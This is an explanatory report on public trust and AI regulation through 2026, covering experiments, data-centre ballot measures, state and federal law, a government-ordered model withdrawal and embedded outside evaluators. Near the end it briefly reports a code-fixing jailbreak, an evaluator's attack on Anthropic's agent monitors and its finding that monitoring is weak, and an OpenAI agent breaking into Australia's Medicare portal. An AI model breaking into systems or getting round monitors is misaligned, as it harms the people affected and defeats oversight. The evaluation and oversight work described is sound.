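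Changing people's beliefs about AI's harms may have little effect on the policies they want. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants a text on AI's energy use. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text made participants' view of AI's environmental impact 29 points more negative but increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The 5.4-point increase would narrowly miss significance on the more usual two-sided test.

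Concern about jobs had a similarly modest effect in an earlier experiment. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. On average, the news changed their support for regulation only slightly, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly, perhaps because they could more easily see what the news meant for their own jobs.

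Who delivers the message has made little difference so far. Brodeur and colleagues randomly attributed the same kind of message to a scientist or a journalist and found almost no difference in its effects. Neither has an obvious stake in AI regulation, though, so an AI company or a president might have more influence, in either direction. A poll in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to testing this, with statements from AI executives, a senator and Pope Leo XIV. Voters agreed most with the Pope, but each speaker said something different, so the result could reflect what was said rather than who said it. A proper test would show everyone the same proposal and randomly vary whether they were told it came from a company, a regulator or a politician.

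### Whether regulation changes trust

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's British survey, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, but people often mispredict their own reactions. Experiments in medicine test the effect of regulation more directly by telling people that an AI product has official approval.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI system would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each participant compared six pairs of medical visits with randomly varied features. Approval of the system by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices, made people 11.1 points more likely to choose a visit. It also raised their ratings of how much they would trust the diagnosis.

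Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous private hospital group, had exactly the same effect as FDA approval, and certification by a local hospital added 7.8 points. A respected private body can therefore reassure people about as well as a federal regulator, at least when they know its name. This experiment is better evidence than polls about unnamed "independent experts". However, few organisations that test advanced AI are as well known as the Mayo Clinic.

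The AI's performance mattered more than oversight. A system better than a specialist gained 32.5 points over one worse than a general practitioner, nearly three times the effect of FDA approval. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points. In practice, patients can seldom check a system's accuracy, so they may rely on approval as a sign of it.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, found similar results when they showed 340 patients labels for an AI-enabled smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. When patients compared two labels, mentioning regulatory approval made them more likely to trust the device. When they saw one label at a time, mentioning approval reduced their doubts and made them more willing to use the device.

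Less familiar certificates have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one experiment in which trust labels increased users' trust in AI and another in which they did not. This may be because a label stops helping once a product seems trustworthy enough, an explanation that *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) also discusses.

Learning that there are no safeguards may affect people's support for AI projects more than learning that there are some. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public imagined working at a technology company whose most advanced AI they believed to be capable of subjective experience. Among those told nothing about safeguards, 42% supported the project, compared with 21% of those told there were none and 48% of those told there were some. The difference between 42% and 48% could be due to chance. Many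 people may assume that some protection exists until they hear otherwise. If so, creating a new AI regulator might add little trust, while news that nobody was checking could greatly reduce it.

All of these experiments measured attitudes to a specific product or project. Someone can trust an approved smartwatch without thinking more highly of the company that made it or the government that approved it. The experiments also presented approval as a settled fact, whereas people hear about real regulators' mistakes. Whether regulating AI would increase trust in AI companies or in government remains untested.

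### Whether trust changes support for regulation

Experiments offer even less evidence on the reverse question, whether a change in trust alters support for AI regulation. The closest evidence is Devine's work in the United Kingdom, in which flattering and unflattering descriptions of the government barely changed how much redistribution people wanted. No experiment seems to have used news of misconduct by an AI company or failure by an AI regulator.

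Any effect would probably be small. Suppose that a story about misconduct lowered trust in AI companies by 0.3 standard deviations. In the American survey by Bullock and colleagues, people with one standard deviation less trust in companies were 0.27 standard deviations more supportive of a slowdown. If that link were entirely causal, the story would raise support by about 0.08 standard deviations, or an eighth of a point on their seven-point scale. For an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need

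2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.08² ≈ 2,450

people in each group. That is a large experiment but a feasible one, since each of the groups in the study by Battiston and colleagues was bigger.

Showing people a story about an AI regulator that wasted its budget would also help to tell the theories apart. The story should reduce support for regulation if the shortcut theory is right, but if distrust of companies creates the demand for regulation, it should have little effect on people who think the companies are dishonest.

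## Whether public support turns into law

Most Americans have told pollsters for years that they want more AI regulation, but by December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI. Three states had passed such laws, though California's and New York's were weaker than the versions their legislatures first approved. When voters could decide directly, as many did on data centres in November 2026, they nearly always chose restrictions. An issue's visibility and the party in power seem to explain this pattern better than trust does.

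### Why a majority may not get its way

Legislators risk little by ignoring a majority that doesn't vote on the issue. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 voters favour safety tests for AI and 200 oppose them. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a legislator who backs the tests gains 8 votes and loses 20.

AI's salience, or importance to voters, has been lower than its poll numbers might suggest. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 campaign. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more participants said they would sign a petition on AI and automation than actually signed one.

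AI companies have much more at stake in a bill than any one voter does. A law that delays a new model by three months could cost its developer a lot of money, while each voter gets a small reduction in the chance of a harm that may never happen. The company therefore has good reason to pay people to read every draft of the bill, while hardly any voters will read it at all.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that this advantage matters most when voters pay little attention to an issue. Culpepper found that senior managers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan usually got the rules they wanted on hostile company takeovers, whichever party governed. Voters weren't following the issue, and legislators and journalists deferred to the managers' expertise. Business did worse on executive pay, which made the front pages and gave politicians a reason to side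 with the public.

AI policy includes both kinds of issue. Most people have an opinion on a data centre at the end of their road, but few have one on whether a law should define a large developer by its revenue or by the cost of the computing power it uses. If Culpepper is right, companies should lose disputes like the first fairly often and win most disputes like the second.

### The dispute over who gets the policies they want

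*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), a well-known study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, casts doubt on whether ordinary Americans' opinions affect policy at all. Gilens and Page examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of people richer than 90% of the population, and the positions of major interest groups.

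Going from the lowest to the highest support among middle-income people raised the estimated chance of a policy change by only 3 percentage points, with support among the affluent and interest groups held constant. The equivalent increases were 76 points for the affluent and 56 for interest groups.

Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence with a regression. The correlation between their support was 0.78. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Peter Enns had argued in 2015 that, because of this overlap, middle-income people are in practice represented about as well as the rich. Gilens answered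 that this is "democracy by coincidence", since people who get what they want only when richer people want it too have no power of their own.

The argument over income matters less for AI, because support for regulation is broad. The finding on interest groups is more relevant and doesn't have the same problem, since the groups' positions were almost unrelated to what the public wanted. The study also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Verasight found 81% support for a federal power to stop the release of risky AI systems. If AI policy followed the older pattern, a proposal that popular would have less than an even chance of becoming law within four years.

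### Data centres on the ballot

Ballot measures let voters bypass the legislature. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November 2026. Of these, 28 were restrictions and 13 would have helped data centres or expressed support for them, though CNBC described all 41 as restrictions. Voters approved 27 of the 28 restrictions and rejected all 13 of the other measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026).

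| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Advisory statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
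| Permission for a particular site or project | 6 | Rejected |
| Review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

By mid-November 2026, voters had decided 47 measures related to data centers and favoured limits in 46 of them (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Four more measures were due in December.

These results overstate how consistently Americans oppose data centres. A measure usually gets on the ballot because residents are angry enough to collect signatures. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) counts 38 measures as of September, of which 31 came from citizens' petitions and 20 were in Ohio. Towns that welcomed the tax revenue mostly didn't hold votes. Four of the 41 measures also concerned plots of land in the same Ohio town, so the results weren't all independent.

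The votes also concerned more than AI. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a town, and its neighbours may worry that their bills will rise to pay for new power lines. Many also use a lot of water for cooling and keep backup diesel generators that pollute the air. The measure in Grove City, Ohio, requires voters' approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs more than half a million gallons of water daily. It would apply equally to a steelworks, and it doesn't address the safety of AI models. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and trusts the company that made it could still support the measure.

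Still, the votes are better evidence than a poll of what people will do, because a town that bans data centres gives up jobs and tax revenue. They also fit Culpepper's theory, since the issue was local, visible and easy to understand. And most of the measures required little trust in government. A ban needs few expert officials to run it, and the measures in Grove City and Janesville, Wisconsin, reserve certain decisions for voters. A law on testing AI models can't easily work this way, because voters would have to rely on someone else to judge the tests.

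### AI money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on US elections but can't give money to candidates, campaigned over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

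Their biggest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Money doesn't seem to have decided the race for either side, since the group that spent more lost and the seat still went to someone who wanted AI regulation.

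The contest may have mattered more as a warning to other legislators. If sponsoring a bill could bring an $8 million campaign against them, some may decide not to sponsor it, and election results won't reveal those decisions. But the industry also became more cautious afterwards. Shortly before the general election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers attributed the low share to the public's growing dislike of AI.

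In the general election, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the night's results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". However, most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, including those backed by the pro-regulation side. A general swing to the Democrats explains this better than voters' views on AI. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) describes how heavy spenders with no particular connection to AI regulation also did badly.

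The totals are also hard to interpret because many reports combine AI money with cryptocurrency money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' super PACs together spent about $250 million and had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But roughly two-thirds of that money came from crypto.

Win rates are even less informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, the main crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Supporting a candidate who is certain to win doesn't change the result, but it may get the donor a sympathetic hearing later. This is closer to lobbying than to persuading voters, and it works equally well whether or not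 voters notice the spending.

Data-centre opposition may have made more difference than the super PACs. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that this opposition helped to shape key races as the Democrats won control of Congress. That is plausible for individual races, but the Democrats gained almost everywhere and would probably have won many of them anyway.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

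California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable models. All three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

California shows how a popular bill's content can change before it becomes law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take safety precautions before training a powerful model and to be able to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the industry strongly opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The law has been in effect since January 2026.

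New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back after technology companies lobbied against it, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). She signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the agreed changes, which included lower penalties and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The law would also cover developers based on annual revenue of at least $500 million, instead of their spending on computing power. A small company with a very dangerous model could therefore escape the main duties. Hardly any voters can have followed this change, and Culpepper would expect companies to do well on such details.

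Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Companies must register by then and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state opened its registration portal in November, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Lobbying weakened the law, but the state still prepared to enforce it.

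The Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress want federal rules to pre-empt, or displace, laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could implicitly override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. Broadband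 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's measures is a statute.

EPIC's legal argument looks strong, since an executive order can't repeal a state's law. But a threat can lead a state to change its law before it loses in court. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and in 2026 the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on notifying people about AI decisions. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". New York, by contrast, enacted the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order.

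In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in Congress that would have required large developers to address catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte's formal bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, included independent audits and stricter duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would stop states from adding obligations for developers on outside audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. The laws in California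 and New York largely cover transparency and incident reporting, so the bill would limit how far states could extend them.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. On 19 November, about two weeks after the Democrats won the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further, as they may with the minimum wage. The dispute is now less about whether the federal government should regulate AI than about whether states could go further than its rules. A poll that asks people if they want "national AI standards" doesn't show which arrangement they prefer, so both sides can cite public support.

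Democrats have other plans for when they take control of Congress in January. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, and the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trump can veto any bill they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

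### Delay in Europe and Britain

The EU already has a comprehensive AI law, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed some of its most demanding parts. These are the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these duties will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

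There was no sign that Europeans had stopped wanting regulation. In the University of Melbourne's survey, support was highest in Finland, an EU member, at 86%. Dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause in 2025, so lobbying is an obvious explanation. Another reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. The two explanations are hard to separate because the industry helps write the standards.

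The same amendment added a ban, effective December 2026, on apps that use AI to create fake nude images of people. Legislators loosened technical rules but tightened the law on a harm that was vivid and easy to understand, as Culpepper's theory would predict. However, a ban on one type of app is also much easier to write than standards for thousands of different systems.

Britain has no general AI law. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, then won a large majority in the House of Commons. Around late 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute found 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. In late November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and indicated that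 such international principles should come before a British bill.

Burnham's order of priorities is defensible, because most leading AI companies are American and a British law might have limited influence on them. But an agreement on principles wouldn't give a British regulator the power to inspect anything, and waiting for other countries could take years. The British case also shows that even a government with a large majority can put off a popular policy if few voters will punish it for the delay.

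### Whether distrust made the difference

Distrust of AI companies probably helps politicians who want to regulate them. Few Americans believe that rules proposed by the industry are meant to protect the public, so a candidate risks little by criticizing the companies, and one who takes their money is easy for opponents to criticize. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

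The level of distrust can't explain when laws pass. Pew found that 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in AI companies in both August 2024 and February 2026. Between those polls, Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another. The differences between the bills explain this better than any change in public opinion. Distrust may create some of the pressure for a law without much influencing what the law contains.

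The evidence that distrust of government prevents regulation is even weaker. Distrust of the federal government on AI rose by five points between the same two Pew surveys, while states were passing their first frontier laws. Trust also doesn't explain why states acted and Congress didn't, since Fathom found almost equal trust in state and federal agencies. Leading the Future asks for one national rulebook instead of many state ones. Its argument is about which government should act, and it hasn't relied on the claim that governments regulate badly.

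Distrust of government might matter indirectly, by influencing how legislators design laws. A Democrat who distrusts Trump's administration has good reason to protect state laws from it, and Trahan's move to floor pre-emption fits that motive. But she made it just after her party won the House and no longer needed to concede as much to Republicans, so party control explains the move equally well.

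Party control also seems to affect whether public support turns into law. Most Republican voters think the government has done too little on AI, but California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed their frontier AI laws. Control by a party sympathetic to regulation isn't enough, though, since Colorado's Democrats weakened their law and Britain's Labour government postponed its bill.

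The clearest evidence of lobbying's influence comes from New York, where the bill became weaker between June and December 2025 after companies lobbied against it. The voters, the governing party and the governor were the same throughout. Hochul may have had other reasons, such as worries about driving AI investment out of the state, but a change in public trust is probably not one of them.

State legislatures could provide a better test in 2027. Democrats gained majorities in at least 11 chambers in November 2026, including both chambers in Arizona, New Hampshire and Wisconsin. Researchers could compare states where Democrats narrowly won a chamber with states where they narrowly failed to, since public trust in AI companies and in government should be about the same in both groups. If frontier AI bills pass mainly in the chambers that changed hands, party control matters more than trust.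 If the bills stall in both groups, lobbying and the low priority voters give the issue are likelier explanations. Records of which companies lobbied in which states would help distinguish the two.

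## Oversight in practice in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 the US government made an AI company withdraw two of its models from every customer within hours, without a new law from Congress. Months later the government was still refusing to publish the rules by which it reviews such models. By contrast, the evaluators who now work inside some AI companies can publish what they find but can't stop a release. Low public trust prevented neither kind of oversight. A bigger weakness, at least in the United States, is that the officials with the most power over AI companies have disclosed less than anyone else about how they use it.

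### The June order and the Anthropic withdrawal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a way of reviewing such models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

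The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, identified several gaps in the order. A major developer could decline to take part, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which organisations would do some of the technical work. It also concentrates on cybersecurity, so it would apparently not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon.

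Still, the order could improve the government's ability to oversee AI. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark for identifying when a model has become dangerous, and that the order creates one. If so, a future Congress that wanted to make testing compulsory could build on that benchmark.

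Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that made a licence mandatory for any export of the company's Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

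The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that involved essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. The company has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't check its account because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence.

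In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing office. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they did not have to approve this letter.

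Commerce relaxed the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a letter of 26 June allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises or if circumstances change.

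The episode showed that the government could stop a leading developer quickly. Its legal right to do so is less clear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce often sends private letters of this kind about chip sales to China, usually because of a possible link to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had never used one so broadly.

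An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules "a strained fit". The rules restrict the release of technology, but a model's future answers don't exist yet, and Commerce's own bureau has said that potential access does not count as release. The department could have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created the relevant category. On 18 June, members of the House wrote to Commerce to ask which laws it was relying on and whether it had followed the required public-notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, so no court ruled on these questions.

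### Licensing without published rules

The June withdrawal now affects how the voluntary framework operates. At the House hearing, a Democrat asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the order's procedure.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it could not launch the model broadly until the administration approved in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The conditions on which Anthropic got its models back also resemble the terms of a licence.

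The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, but conservatives and libertarians make much the same complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme an involuntary system of preapproval as early as June. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that keeping the rules secret violates the rule of law. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order continues the administration's habit of governing by broad discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking.

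Licensing itself is a normal way to handle dangerous products. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe AI through a transparent process set out in law, and the Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. They object that developers can't find out in advance what they have to do, and that nobody can tell whether the government treats rival companies alike. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that, before an election, secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the current arrangement the public might never know if it did.

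The lack of an explanation also made people more likely to suspect revenge. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict military uses of its Claude models, and in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspects that the withdrawal was another attempt to hurt the company. But the government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which suggests that revenge was not the only motive. The Commerce Department could have dispelled much of the suspicion by describing the threat and telling other developers what would lead to the same treatment.

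The administration finished the framework around the end of July, then told a handful of companies in meetings that it would not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people at those meetings. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models, so developers of models anyone can download are exempt, and that it doesn't clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a model within its scope. Semafor reported that companies outside the meetings might not volunteer for a review because they didn't know enough about it. Secrecy therefore favours large companies, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, which also describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the document published.

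Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of presidential power, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework. The group wanted to know, among other things, which companies take part and what legal authority the framework rests on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

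The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages. The framework is seven pages and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The earliest is from 25 June, so officials were approving partners about five weeks before they had a finished framework. The government cited only one document for its legal authority, a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld.

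Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking test, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried the government most. The reasons for keeping the terms of participation or the legal basis secret are less clear. Few people think the United States helps anyone build a missile by publishing its export rules for missile parts.

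### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have meanwhile begun to admit outsiders voluntarily. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, started work inside Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators can see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

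Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reports that six METR employees at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. OpenAI followed in mid-November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or study AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the terms.

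| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Limited to a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |

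Anthropic's terms give the evaluator more freedom. "Confidential information" could include nearly anything a company hasn't published, whereas a fixed list is harder to interpret so broadly. METR can also tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. That makes it riskier for Anthropic to use redactions to hide embarrassing findings. The advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that it involves four organisations with different specialities, so one might notice a problem that another misses. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but they have less access and more limited publishing rights than METR.

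Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom US bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank can't remove its examiners and their regulator can order it to change what it does, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can't order changes. METR can publish its reports, however, whereas the law keeps bank examiners' reports confidential.

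In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the industry. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these would often be barred from auditing the company.

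The objection about authority is clearly correct. The objection about independence is harder to judge, because few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked with or lived near the people who build them. A government that insisted on evaluators with no such ties might end up with evaluators who were easy to fool. METR's published work is more direct evidence of whether its ties make it lenient. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

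On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and it gave less credit than Anthropic did to the company's safeguards and training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version had persuaded METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

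So an outside evaluator can publicly contradict a company on something important. The disagreement also matters in practice, because if a risk is low only due to the models' limited abilities, it will grow as they improve. However, METR accepted the company's conclusion, and Anthropic didn't have to delay or withdraw anything as a result. Both would face a harder test if, a week before a model's launch, METR concluded that it was too dangerous to release. The review also came out only five days after Anthropic announced the employee-like access, so it is little evidence of what METR will find with that access.

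Readers have to take METR's word for the withheld examples. Repeatable tests would help, since a second organisation could check the results. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### A breach reported three months late

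In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was preparing tougher measures on AI.

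Australia had every legal power it needed to investigate a break-in to its own systems, but it lacked the information. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify people, which doesn't work if that organisation hasn't noticed the breach. Only the developer can search the logs of its own agents. If it doesn't search them, or doesn't report what it finds, even a government with excellent investigators and strong laws may not learn of the break-in.

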